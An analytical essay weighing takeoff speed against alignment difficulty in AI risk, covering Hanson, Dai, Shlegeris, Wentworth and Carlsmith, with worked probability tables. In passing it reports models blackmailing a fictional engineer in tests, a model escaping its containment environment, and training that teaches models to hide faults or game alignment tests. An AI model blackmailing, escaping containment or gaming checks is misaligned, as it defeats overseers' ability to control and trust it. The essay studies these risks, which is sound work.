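In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson compares foom with the future he expects by default, in which more powerful descendants no longer share our values. He finds three main differences. In foom, the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, a difference he doubts can matter much. Change is also much faster, which he considers implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a world of many AIs to respect the property of obsolete humans.

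On this view, speed mainly determines who has to live through the change. Hanson (2012), in a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, pointed out that when change speeds up and lifespans do not get shorter, people see more change in one lifetime and have to live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. Almost everyone alive at the start would meet people with unrecognisable values if the change took ten years, but nobody would if it took a thousand.

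Ben Garfinkel agrees that no generation has really chosen its future. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting, or that states and slavery would follow. He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they worry about "losing control" of the future. They might mean that even the most powerful people would have little influence over their own lives, that future people would be unusually unhappy with their world, or that humanity would miss a rare chance to coordinate. He thinks all of these could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. But he is more worried than Hanson about AI values, because human biology pushes people towards certain values and AIs need not have the same bias.

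Katja Grace made a similar point in a conversation with Hanson, which Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She suggested that human values change a lot on the surface, but that core values, such as wanting to be happy, have changed much less. Hanson answered that ancient people cared less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how much human values can vary.

### Is it wrong to fear AIs for being different?

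Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. In a series of essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith replies that some differences are worth fearing. A person who dislikes murder has good reason to fear a neighbour who enjoys it. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AIs trained to fit into a human economy will have human-like values, or that laws will keep protecting people once AIs hold most of the power.

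*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) develops this point about laws with a model in which cooperation ends once an AI neither needs people nor cares about them. In the model, institutions can protect people only while the AI's dependence on people plus its losses from a conflict exceed the share of resources people need. Those losses must also stay large compared with what the AI can produce. If the model is right, the shared institutions that Hanson relied on in 2008 would protect people only while the AIs stood to lose a lot by breaking the rules.

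Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about future humans more seriously. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants created a world we would find worthless after careful thought. Hanson treats this as a reason to be less afraid of AI in particular. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cares about the future should then want *more* influence over the values of future people. He calls this the "good future" part of the alignment problem, separate from the part about not killing everyone.

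Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make our values more like theirs. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. Even beings that wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

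Hanson can't easily use this defence of change, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change. Carlsmith therefore has the stronger argument on whether to worry about drift. But he admits he is uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, and he thinks people who work on alignment should take that discomfort seriously.

### One AI or a whole society?

Whether a catastrophe can happen without misalignment depends partly on what has to be aligned. Kulveit and colleagues use the word both for AIs and for institutions, to mean how far either one satisfies what people want. The main scenarios look different depending on which is meant:

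| Scenario | Does each AI do what its operator wants? | Does society give people what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow failure | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | It can | No |
| A small group seizes power with obedient AI | Yes | Only that group |
| Hanson's drifting values | It can | Perhaps the people alive at the time, but not people today |

Three of the four scenarios are possible without any misalignment between an individual AI and its operator. All four involve misalignment of some kind at the level of a whole society, though Hanson's does so only by the standards of people alive today.

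The wider meaning of misalignment is useful because it draws attention to problems that work on individual models would not solve. Garfinkel's example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear weapons under international control. It failed for political reasons that better bomb design would not have fixed. But if every outcome that people hate counts as misalignment, "misalignment causes every catastrophe" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone work out what to fix.

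Alignment in the wider sense is also harder to separate from takeoff speed. The speed of AI progress does not by itself change a particular AI's goals. But a society stays aligned through laws, elections and customs, which take years to adapt. If AI changes the economy faster than these can adapt, a society can stop serving its people even though no AI's goals have changed.

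## If takeoff is slow, is alignment work still urgent?

A slow takeoff can still end badly, so somebody will have to solve alignment eventually, though the work may not have to start early. In 2010, a reader of the LessWrong post *What I would like the SIAI to publish* objected that nobody had convincingly shown a hard takeoff to be inevitable. Another reader replied that nobody needed to. In that reader's view, alignment research is useful if misaligned AI might be dangerous, which they considered easy to show, and urgent if the probability of a hard takeoff is more than about 2 per cent.

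In 2013, a LessWrong commenter complained that others regularly treated a hard takeoff as necessary to justify any alignment research. An AI that gradually became a global power strong enough to threaten people would be enough to justify the research.

The 2 per cent was only a rough guess, and alignment work could be urgent even without a hard takeoff. Waiting for a clear warning is safe only if the research takes less time than the window between that warning and the last moment at which the research could still help. A fast takeoff makes this window very short. In a slow takeoff it might be ten years, which is enough for a five-year project but not a fifteen-year one. The window could also be short in a slow takeoff if the warning came late.

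### Hanson's case for waiting

In a 2017 blog post, Hanson argued that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI so far in advance, although almost nobody still discussed how likely it was. He compared AIs to organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are far more powerful than most individuals, and in his view more intelligent too, yet none of them has destroyed the world. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, rather than by approving their every action or studying their motives. People harmed by a company can sue it, stop buying from it, shun its managers and get their government to act against it.

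The owners of an organisation also have good reasons to keep it under control, since if they fail they lose their investment and may have to pay damages. Hanson thought the same would be true of AI. In his view, its developers should worry about losing control, but everyone else could mostly wait and deal with problems as they came up.

One of his two exceptions was a local explosion, in which a small team's AI would become more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. Law and competition could not restrain such a system, so safety might depend on its initial design. He stressed, as he had in 2008, that fast growth across the whole economy would not by itself cause a local explosion.

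His other exception was for people who want the present generation to keep control of all future ones. He thought this problem was very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

On 4 August he added a Twitter poll asking why AI risk might be a priority now, with three possible answers: foom, value drift that gives the future bad values by default, and a collapse of property rights. The third is a problem for his essay, because courts and contracts can't restrain an organisation strong enough to ignore them. Unlike an organisation made of AIs, existing organisations also need people, who can refuse orders. His comparison leaves out this dependence, which Kulveit and colleagues later stressed.

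Hanson gave more reasons for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He argued that people will know more about AI later, and that money they save now will have grown by then. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thought even founding a field of study then would have been silly, because a field is only worth building shortly before people need it.

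Engineers prepare for accidents that never happen. The designers of a nuclear power station consider everything that could break, alone or in pairs, but Hanson pointed out that they need a detailed design to do this. Most technologies also go wrong on a small scale first, so people could wait for actual car crashes before working out how to prevent them. He accepted that there are exceptions, such as weapons that countries should agree not to build, but doubted that anyone in the year 1000 could have done much with that insight.

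He did not want everyone to ignore AI. He thought somebody should always be asking whether the time had come, and that 10 to 100 researchers would be enough. He was more bothered by how much attention AI risk received from the few people who think seriously about the future. He suggested a book of twenty chapters on different future scenarios, one of them about AI risk. He also feared the public would stop listening, as it had with the enthusiasts who had been saying for fifty years that it was time to colonise space.

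### How far away did AGI have to be?

Hanson's case depended on AGI being distant and on progress towards it being gradual. He told AI Impacts that if AGI might appear all at once, with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in any one year, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something. But he thought that AI, like most technology, improves through many small advances, so people would see that AGI was not close.

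In a simple model, the chance of AGI arriving soon depends heavily on how many breakthroughs it needs. Suppose the breakthroughs come one after another at random times, and the total wait averages 200 years however many are needed. The chance of AGI within 20 years is then 9.5 per cent if it needs one breakthrough, 0.08 per cent if it needs four, and about one in nine million if it needs ten.

However, the model assumes that the average time to AGI is known. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the true average is 20 years, the chance of AGI within 20 years in the four-breakthrough case rises from 0.08 per cent to about 6 per cent. Nearly all of that 6 per cent comes from the possibility that the forecaster's average is wrong. Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to wait only if the forecaster also has a reliable estimate of how long AGI will take.

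Hanson trusted AI researchers' reports of how far their own subfields had come in twenty years more than their guesses about when AGI would arrive. He noted that in one survey, researchers' date for most people losing their jobs was about twice as far off as their date for computers being able to do almost everything. He also had ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of job in the United States were. The features that predicted automation were mundane, and they had hardly changed in twenty years.

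### Four reasons not to wait

Wei Dai drafted a reply to Hanson's essay in August 2017 and published it later. He gave four reasons for urgency that do not require foom:

1. Property rights will probably not survive a large difference in ability between people and AIs. This is true whether one AI pulls ahead or all of them do.
2. Aligning an AI and protecting it against value drift will probably make it much more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
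3. AIs may gain control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people. Human values could then end up with a very small share of the universe even if property rights hold.
4. By the time it is obvious that alignment is difficult, superintelligence may not be far off. It could change people's beliefs and values with propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Dai did not know how he would protect his own mind without an equally capable AI on his side.

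One commenter disputed the second reason, arguing that developers will have to make AI controllable anyway, since an AI that nobody can control is useless to its owner. They distinguished this easier problem from the harder one of giving an AI human values in full. Companies have a strong incentive to solve the easier problem. But Christiano's example of a police force, which hides crimes because its reward depends on the statistics, shows that a system can be useful to its owner for years while pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

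Dai's first reason is mainly about whether there is a danger without foom. The other three are about how much time there would be to respond, and together they imply that alignment methods must be ready by about the time human-level AI arrives. None of the four shows when alignment work has to start. Someone who expected AGI in 2150 could accept them all and still do nothing in 2017, unless the research would take more than a century.

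Dai thought alignment work might still be urgent if takeoff is slow. The safest approaches he knew of required solving hard philosophical problems, and he considered it "pretty hopeless" to start on these with only ten years' clear warning. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected the useful work to begin once people could see what the relevant AIs were like. Dai asked why people could not do philosophical work alongside that.

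### Can researchers save their effort for later?

Hanson wrote in the same discussion that solving a problem is mostly a matter of "total resources devoted, not time devoted". If that is true, it is better to invest money now and spend it on alignment later. A million dollars that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation becomes about 11.5 million in fifty years, and it would then go to people who know much more about AI.

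Others replied that extra money does not speed up research so easily. One pointed out that a thousandfold increase in spending on various sciences had not made them advance a thousand times as fast, possibly because the easiest discoveries come first, very talented people are scarce, or large groups are hard to coordinate. Another compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. As a field becomes more specialised, newcomers also have to study longer before they can contribute.

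One commenter offered a rough formula for software:

output = time × log(number of programmers)

By this formula, a project that takes ten programmers nine years would take a thousand programmers three years, and finishing it in two years would require more than 30,000. The formula can't be exactly right, since it implies that a programmer working alone produces nothing. But if adding people speeds up alignment research in anything like this way, a large budget can't make up for having little warning.

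The same formula would be too pessimistic if alignment needs a single insight that a small team could have, as public-key encryption did. Many teams could then try separately. If twenty independent teams each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64 per cent. The Moon landing, by contrast, required thousands of people to build parts that worked together. Nobody knows whether alignment is more like public-key encryption or the Moon landing, and it probably includes problems of both kinds.

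Dai added that researchers' labor can't be saved for later. If an alignment researcher takes a different job this year, there won't be more researchers in twenty years as a result. Donors can save money, but Dai expected them to have plenty of it once the danger was obvious, and to have trouble finding qualified people to pay. Hanson answered that if no resources could be moved between times or uses, there was nothing to debate. He also warned against taking researchers' word that their work is urgent, since people in most fields want more funding for their own work. Dai replied that Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was paying for other people's alignment research with his own money.

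Hanson's point about waiting for details is strongest for engineering. When a solution depends on a particular design, much of the early work will turn out to be about the wrong design. Dai has the better argument about researchers, because waiting is harder to justify when people need years to learn the subject or to find out what the problem is.

### Which of Hanson's assumptions still hold?

In 2019 Hanson thought AGI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was close to AGI. Christiano had given a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and a 35 per cent chance within twenty. In his exchange with Dai, Hanson called Christiano's forecasts "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them.

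Neither period is over, and most people still have jobs, so Hanson could still win those bets. But recent progress is very hard to reconcile with his belief that AGI was still a century or more away. The president of OpenAI said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived. People who use stricter definitions disagree, but AI agents have carried out all the engineering for research projects, and one has handled the later stages of another model's training. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

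Hanson's predictions about how AGI would be developed have held up better. No small team has left the rest of the world behind, and the leading companies remain rivals. A commenter on the 2010 LessWrong post wrote that most AI researchers imagined the first AGI coming from something like the Manhattan Project, with plenty of money to spend on safety, while people who expected foom imagined something like the Wright brothers at Kitty Hawk, with a few people in a basement finding the last missing insight. Frontier AI is now a huge industrial effort, much closer to the Manhattan Project, although Byrnes still expects something like the Wright brothers.

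Hanson's advice depended on AGI being both gradual and distant, so it no longer supports waiting. He thought the time to work on a problem is when a real system goes wrong. Researchers have since watched models blackmail a fictional engineer, and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from the environment meant to contain it. Hanson also told AI Impacts that he had no objection to Christiano's strategy of having AIs check slightly more capable AIs if human-level AI was likely within twenty years and would resemble existing systems, though he thought this was improbable. He had suggested a system to track progress and indicate when to start work, and evaluations such as METR's now serve part of that purpose.

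### What will companies fix by themselves?

Even if alignment work is urgent in a slow takeoff, it may differ from the work needed in a fast one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that takeoff speed should change what early researchers do. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the alignment research themselves. They can choose a technical problem that needs solving and try to solve it.

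In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a very big business before AGI arrives. Companies run into many alignment problems in weaker systems and employ large numbers of people to solve them. Shlegeris described early researchers as taking part in a "weird collaboration across time" with these later and more numerous colleagues, who may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. The early researchers should work on what they expect the others to neglect. Besides answering technical questions, they need to guess what will be obvious to whom, and when.

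Shlegeris had changed his mind about three methods that alignment researchers had proposed. The first is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. The second is debate, in which AIs argue against each other and a person judges. The third is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person with help from several copies of an AI gives better answers than one copy could, developers train a new AI to match those answers, and the process repeats. He came to think that companies would use simple versions of all three without being urged to, because people who already rely on AI to answer questions will naturally ask it to help them evaluate the next AI.

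He therefore saw the work of Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who had developed some of these ideas, as a study of how far such methods could go. He summed this up in the slogan "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", which he admitted was slightly exaggerated. He did not know whether companies would push the methods to their limits.

### Will training hide the problems?

John Wentworth agreed with Shlegeris that alignment problems would appear early in a slow takeoff, but disagreed that they would make the danger more obvious. He expected developers' training methods to hide the problems. A model that learns from human feedback gets a higher reward for answers that look good to the person judging them, so it learns to avoid the mistakes that person would notice and keeps making the others. The most successful products at any time will be the ones whose faults are hardest to see, and the companies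 that sell them will have little reason to look for those faults.

A defender of Shlegeris's view gave Facebook's newsfeed as a counterexample. Its algorithm chose posts that people would click on, and most AI researchers could tell from their own experience that this was not quite what users wanted. Wentworth answered that the problem did not last precisely because people could see it. Users were unhappy, so Facebook changed what it measured. A user who sees only opinions they already agree with may be happy with their feed, so that problem lasts longer, but other people can still notice it and complain. He was most worried about effects that nobody notices or connects with the newsfeed. He could not give a well-known example because such effects are, by their nature, not well known.

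He also thought that fixing a visible problem could create a hidden one. When people complained about misinformation, Facebook began promoting official sources, which he said were often wrong. An error that every official source repeats is much harder to detect.

When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail tests, the training removed the fault that the tests measured but left others, which supports part of Wentworth's argument. But Anthropic's researchers found the remaining faults with a broader audit and published them. Wentworth's prediction that the danger would never look much more obvious was therefore too strong, at least for models that are not yet good at deceiving their developers.

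If Wentworth is right about which faults companies will miss, he has found the kind of gap that Shlegeris told early researchers to look for. Both arguments favour work on detecting misalignment that users can't see, since customers will demand fixes for the rest.

Even when companies do fix problems, the fixes may not carry over to other kinds of AI. One commenter imagined a developer who trains a self-driving car in a simulator and adds a correction each time the car finds a way to cheat. After 1,001 corrections, the car behaves well most of the time. But the corrections include things like a slight preference for looking at street signs, which would be no use for a different kind of AI. A slow takeoff could produce an enormous amount of alignment work like this, with very little of it helping with AGI. Kutasov and colleagues' success with training on ethical advice suggests that some methods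 carry over much further, so it would be useful for researchers to find out which ones do.

### What should people work on first?

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that in a fast takeoff, researchers have to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error, so that it is ready to put into the AI. In a slow takeoff, they don't need to get everything right in advance. But governments, companies and many other groups will affect the outcome, so people will have many chances to influence it and nobody will be in control. For this reason, some people who expect a slow takeoff put more effort into laws and institutions than into technical research.

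Someone who is unsure how fast takeoff will be might still concentrate on the fast case. A commenter on Dai's reply argued that if the chances are even, and a slow takeoff would bring in ten times as much funding later, today's money should go to the scenario that nobody will have time to fund. Suppose that an extra dollar achieves a tenth as much when total spending is ten times as high. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, preparing for it is the better use of today's money when

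*p* > (1 − *p*)/10

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This is a good argument for work that later money could replace. It does not apply to work that takes so long that later money can't buy it, and such work may be worth starting early in either case.

The arguments so far suggest roughly these priorities:

| Work | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults that users notice | Useful only if the fixes still work on a much more capable AI | Companies will do most of it |
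| Detecting hidden misalignment | Researchers must have reliable tests before takeoff begins | Customers will not demand it, so early researchers can add a lot |
| Theory of how to give an AI good goals | Researchers must finish it beforehand | They can test ideas on weaker AIs, but may still need to start early |
| Laws and international agreements | Governments must have them in place beforehand | Governments can revise them, but need time to negotiate |

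### Work that takes a long time

Another commenter on Shlegeris's essay thought that people should keep working on basic technical problems even if they were certain that takeoff would be slow. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the research will finish too late, however large *N* is. Most of the hours people ever spend on alignment may well come during takeoff, but the commenter thought that research also needs calendar time, because ideas have to build on one another.

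Some discoveries are also worth more if they come early. Suppose researchers proved that no AI built with current methods can be safe. The world would then need to ban those methods and find others, which would be easier before companies had spent another five years and a great deal of money on them. Similarly, researchers can steer the field towards a safer type of AI only if they know which type is safer long before anyone builds AGI.

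Once researchers have a solution, everyone with enough computing power to build a dangerous AI would need to understand, accept and use it. The commenter noted that evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be generally accepted, as researchers gathered evidence, wrote good textbooks and, in some cases, waited for stubborn opponents to die. Mathematicians, by contrast, often accept a new proof within months.

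Someone else pointed out that bias in machine learning had become a widely recognised problem in about five years. The commenter replied that agreeing on a problem is easier than agreeing on what to do about it. Bridge builders have safety rules that are clear, compulsory and hard to get wrong, and nothing comparable existed for bias. Even the standard remedies were open to question. If a facial recognition system works badly on black faces, developers usually train it on more black faces, but this also makes the system more effective for surveilling black people. A third participant thought this was still a lot of progress for five years, since experts on bias had by then gained influential positions in an American presidential administration.

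AI assistants could shorten some of this work. In tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents were much better at engineering than at original research. While that remains true, researchers can postpone alignment experiments that mostly need programming until assistants improve, and spend more of their time working out what to test. If AIs become good at that too, theory may also go faster, provided people can check the results. Faster research would do less to shorten the years governments and rival companies need to agree on a rule and put it into practice.

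## How could one measure which question matters more?

A government that could pay either for alignment research or for an agreement to slow AI down would want to know which matters more. "Matters more" can mean at least three things:

- Settling the question well would lower the risk of catastrophe more.
- The question explains more of the disagreement between people.
- People can influence the answer more easily.

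The factor that most affects risk can differ from the one experts argue about and the one that is easiest to act on. For example, a bridge's safety may depend mostly on its foundations, while the engineers argue only about its cables and the city finds it easiest to ban heavy lorries.

### Which would lower the risk more?

Some invented numbers show how to make the comparison. Suppose that a fast takeoff and a misaligned AI each have a 50 per cent chance, independently. Each of the four combinations then has a 25 per cent chance. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe in each is as follows:

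| | Misaligned AI | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Slow takeoff | 30 per cent | 5 per cent |

The total risk is the average of the four figures, or about 26 per cent. Guaranteeing alignment would leave only the right-hand column and reduce the risk to 7.5 per cent. Guaranteeing a slow takeoff instead would leave only the bottom row and reduce the risk to 17.5 per cent, so alignment matters more by this measure.

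Now suppose that people would nearly always catch and correct a misaligned AI in a slow takeoff, so that the risk in that case falls from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. The total risk is then 20 per cent. Guaranteeing alignment would reduce it to 7.5 per cent, and guaranteeing a slow takeoff would reduce it to 5 per cent, so speed now matters more. Collier, MacAskill and Yudkowsky disagree about the risk from a misaligned AI in a slow takeoff, and changing that number alone reverses the ranking when it passes 10 per cent, which is the risk from an aligned AI in a fast takeoff.

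The 60 per cent for a fast takeoff with a misaligned AI doesn't affect the ranking, because guaranteeing either a slow takeoff or an aligned AI would rule that case out. People argue about this scenario most, but to decide which guarantee would be better, they would have to compare the two cases in which only one thing goes wrong, which are a fast takeoff with an aligned AI and a slow takeoff with a misaligned one.

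The ranking also depends on how likely each problem is. With the original 30 per cent, a guaranteed slow takeoff would be better than guaranteed alignment if the chance of misalignment were below 10 per cent, because AI would then usually be aligned without the guarantee.

### Why can't the credit be divided?

It is tempting to go further and ask what share of the danger comes from each problem. In the original example, guaranteeing both alignment and a slow takeoff lowers the risk from 26.25 to 5 per cent, a fall of 21.25 points. How much of that each guarantee deserves depends on which comes first:

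| Order | Fall due to alignment | Fall due to slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment first | 18.75 points | 2.5 points |
| Slow takeoff first | 12.5 points | 8.75 points |

An average of the two rows would not describe anything that happens, because the effects of takeoff speed and value alignment depend on each other and can't be split into separate shares.

Dividing the credit is even harder if slower progress makes alignment more likely. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 60 per cent in a fast takeoff and 40 per cent in a slow one. The total risk is then 27.5 per cent, and a guaranteed slow takeoff lowers it to 15 per cent, a fall of 12.5 points. Part of that fall happens because misaligned AIs do less harm when people have time to react, and part because fewer AIs are misaligned. The second part is 2.5 or 5 points, again depending on which change one counts first. People who campaign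 for a slowdown and people who work on alignment could both fairly claim credit for those points.

A strong enough effect could remove the difference between the two guarantees. For example, if only 10 per cent of AIs were misaligned in a slow takeoff, guaranteeing a slow takeoff would reduce the risk to 7.5 per cent, the same as guaranteeing alignment would.

### Does a slow takeoff always help?

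So far the examples have assumed that a slow takeoff never makes anything worse. In 2020 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum listed ways in which it might. The writer thought a slow takeoff was safer on the whole, but not in every respect. The table shows some of the effects and where each would enter the example:

| What may happen in a slow takeoff | Effect on risk | What changes in the example |
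|---|---|---|
| Developers experiment on weaker AIs first | Lowers it | Chance of misalignment |
| Outsiders notice a dangerous project and step in | Lowers it | Risk from a misaligned AI |
| People get used to AI and dismiss warnings as alarmist | Raises it | Risk from a misaligned AI |
| Society depends on AI too much to halt it | Raises it | Risk from a misaligned AI |
| Many projects build powerful AI, or developers tinker with the goals of an AI that was working well | Raises it | Chance of misalignment |
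| Mass unemployment leads to unrest | Raises it | Risk even from an aligned AI |

One writer worried that a slow takeoff may have no obvious moment at which the danger begins, so researchers may take each small step without a careful review. Two earlier projects did have such a moment, so people knew when to check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN ran its particle collider, scientists checked whether it could destroy the Earth. The writer admitted that nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the answer had been less reassuring.

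Some of these effects raise the disputed 30 per cent and others lower it. The essay doesn't estimate their sizes, and there are too few historical examples in it to estimate them from. It is still useful because it shows that a person can't argue from a slow takeoff to a figure of 5 per cent without explaining why institutions would use the time well.

### Where does speed enter Carlsmith's estimate?

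Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070 shows how a real forecast can treat the two questions differently. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65 per cent |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent |
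| It is much harder to build such AI so that it would not seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40 per cent |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65 per cent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 per cent |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

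Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent. The difficulty of alignment is the third premise. If it were certainly true, the estimate would rise to about 13 per cent, and if it were certainly false, the estimate would fall to zero. Takeoff speed is not a premise at all.

But speed affects the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith thought the fourth might be false partly because he expected plenty of "warning shots", in which people catch weaker AIs lying, breaking out of a closed environment or taking resources. If powerful AI arrives soon after the first warning shots, people have little time to act on them. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused. He thought people might well stop things from getting much worse, especially in a slower takeoff.

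He found historical precedents on both sides. High-profile accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have mostly avoided human cloning. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse.

Suppose that a slow takeoff would lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises to 50 and 25 per cent, and that a fast one would raise them to 80 and 60 per cent. With these invented numbers, the total would be 2.5 per cent in a slow takeoff and 9.5 per cent in a fast one. Speed would change the risk almost fourfold even though it is not one of the listed premises.

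A list of premises is a poor guide to what matters, because the same argument can be divided into premises in different ways. Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The total is about the same, although the incentives to build AI are no longer a separate premise. He worried that multiplying many probabilities may give too low an answer, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain.

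His estimate also can't show that alignment matters more than speed, because he counted only catastrophes in which misaligned AIs seek power. He left out, for example, catastrophes in which an obedient AI gives power to the wrong people. In the four-case example, this is like setting both numbers in the aligned column to zero. Guaranteed alignment would then remove all the risk by definition, so no guarantee about speed could remove more.

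When Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, he gave only the new total, so he may not have become more pessimistic about alignment or takeoff. Certainty about the first two premises, with the other four unchanged, would raise the estimate to 9.9 per cent. Recent progress has made the first premise look much more likely than 65 per cent.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. That range is far wider than the fourfold difference above between a slow and a fast takeoff, so even a careful forecaster would have trouble measuring the effect of speed this way.

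### Which explains more of the disagreement?

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the remaining disagreement about AI risk is mostly about takeoff speed. Ten years earlier, people argued about whether AGI was a century away or might be only twenty years away. Now many people who aren't worried about AI also expect AGI within ten years, or think it is already here. The writer suspects they aren't worried because they expect AI to change the physical world very slowly.

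To compare opinions, the writer imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI would first spend some months improving itself, with little visible effect on physical technology, and then produce centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. In a slow takeoff, AI has to automate the factories and chip production it depends on before growth can explode, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. The writer thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI might add half a percentage point to economic growth, or only stop it from falling below 2 per cent for a while.

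Many other conclusions depend on how much AI speeds up progress. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on everyone else. A misaligned AI could also kill everyone far more easily if it could quickly invent a plague and machines that let it survive without people. Someone who expects AI to add only half a percentage point to growth has little reason to fear either outcome, whatever the AI's goals are.

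This convincingly explains why some people worry about AI and others don't. It works less well for disagreements among people who all expect AI to transform the world. MacAskill, for example, expects very rapid progress but is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, mostly because he thinks people and weaker AIs may solve alignment in time.

Agreement about today's models doesn't settle that dispute either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what an average person would want after the same reflection, but he was still very worried about alignment in future models.

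The question about scientific progress also combines how fast AI advances with how much it can ever achieve. A person who thinks AI will never speed up science much may think that experiments, factories and regulation limit progress more than a shortage of intelligence does, which is a view about AI's limits as well as its speed.

The essay relies on its writer's impressions, and testing them would take a survey. The survey would have to ask each person how likely a fast takeoff is, how likely misalignment is, and how dangerous each of the four combinations of fast or slow takeoff and aligned or misaligned AI would be. Researchers could then swap one answer at a time between a worried person and a sceptic and see how much of the gap between their risk estimates closes. A survey that asked only when AGI will arrive, or only how likely a catastrophe is, wouldn't allow this comparison.

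Suppose a worried person and a sceptic both accept the four risks in the first table above. The worried person gives a fast takeoff an 80 per cent chance and misalignment 70 per cent, while the sceptic gives them 10 and 20 per cent. Their estimates of the total risk are then 40.5 and 11 per cent. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 18 per cent if the sceptic adopted only the worried person's view of speed, and to about 25 per cent if the sceptic adopted only the view of alignment. Alignment therefore explains more of the disagreement between these two, though it might not for another pair.

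Even a good survey of this kind would not show what to work on. Suppose two people both give misalignment a 50 per cent chance, but the first gives a fast takeoff 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent. With the same four risks for the combinations of takeoff speed and alignment, their estimates of the total risk are about 33 and 19 per cent, and they differ only because the two disagree about takeoff speed. Yet both should prefer guaranteed alignment to a guaranteed slow takeoff. Guaranteed alignment would lower the first person's estimate to 9.5 per cent and the second's to 5.5 per cent, while a guaranteed slow takeoff would leave both at 17.5 per cent.

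### Which is easier to influence?

Nobody can guarantee alignment or a slow takeoff, so people have to compare smaller improvements. In the original four-case example, lowering the chance of misalignment from 50 to 40 per cent reduces the total risk by 3.75 percentage points. Lowering the chance of a fast takeoff by the same amount reduces it by 1.75 percentage points. Working on alignment is therefore the better choice unless the same money or effort would lower the chance of a fast takeoff by more than twice as much.

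Companies can affect speed simply by training less. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Companies have no equivalent control over alignment. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A company can check that it did less training last month more easily than it can check that its newest model has better goals.

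Whether takeoff speed or alignment is easier to influence depends on who is trying. Someone who runs or regulates an AI company has some influence over takeoff speed. A researcher with an idea for detecting deception can't slow the industry down alone, and may do much more good by working on alignment. The answer also depends on rivals, because one company's slowdown has a limited effect on takeoff if the others carry on.

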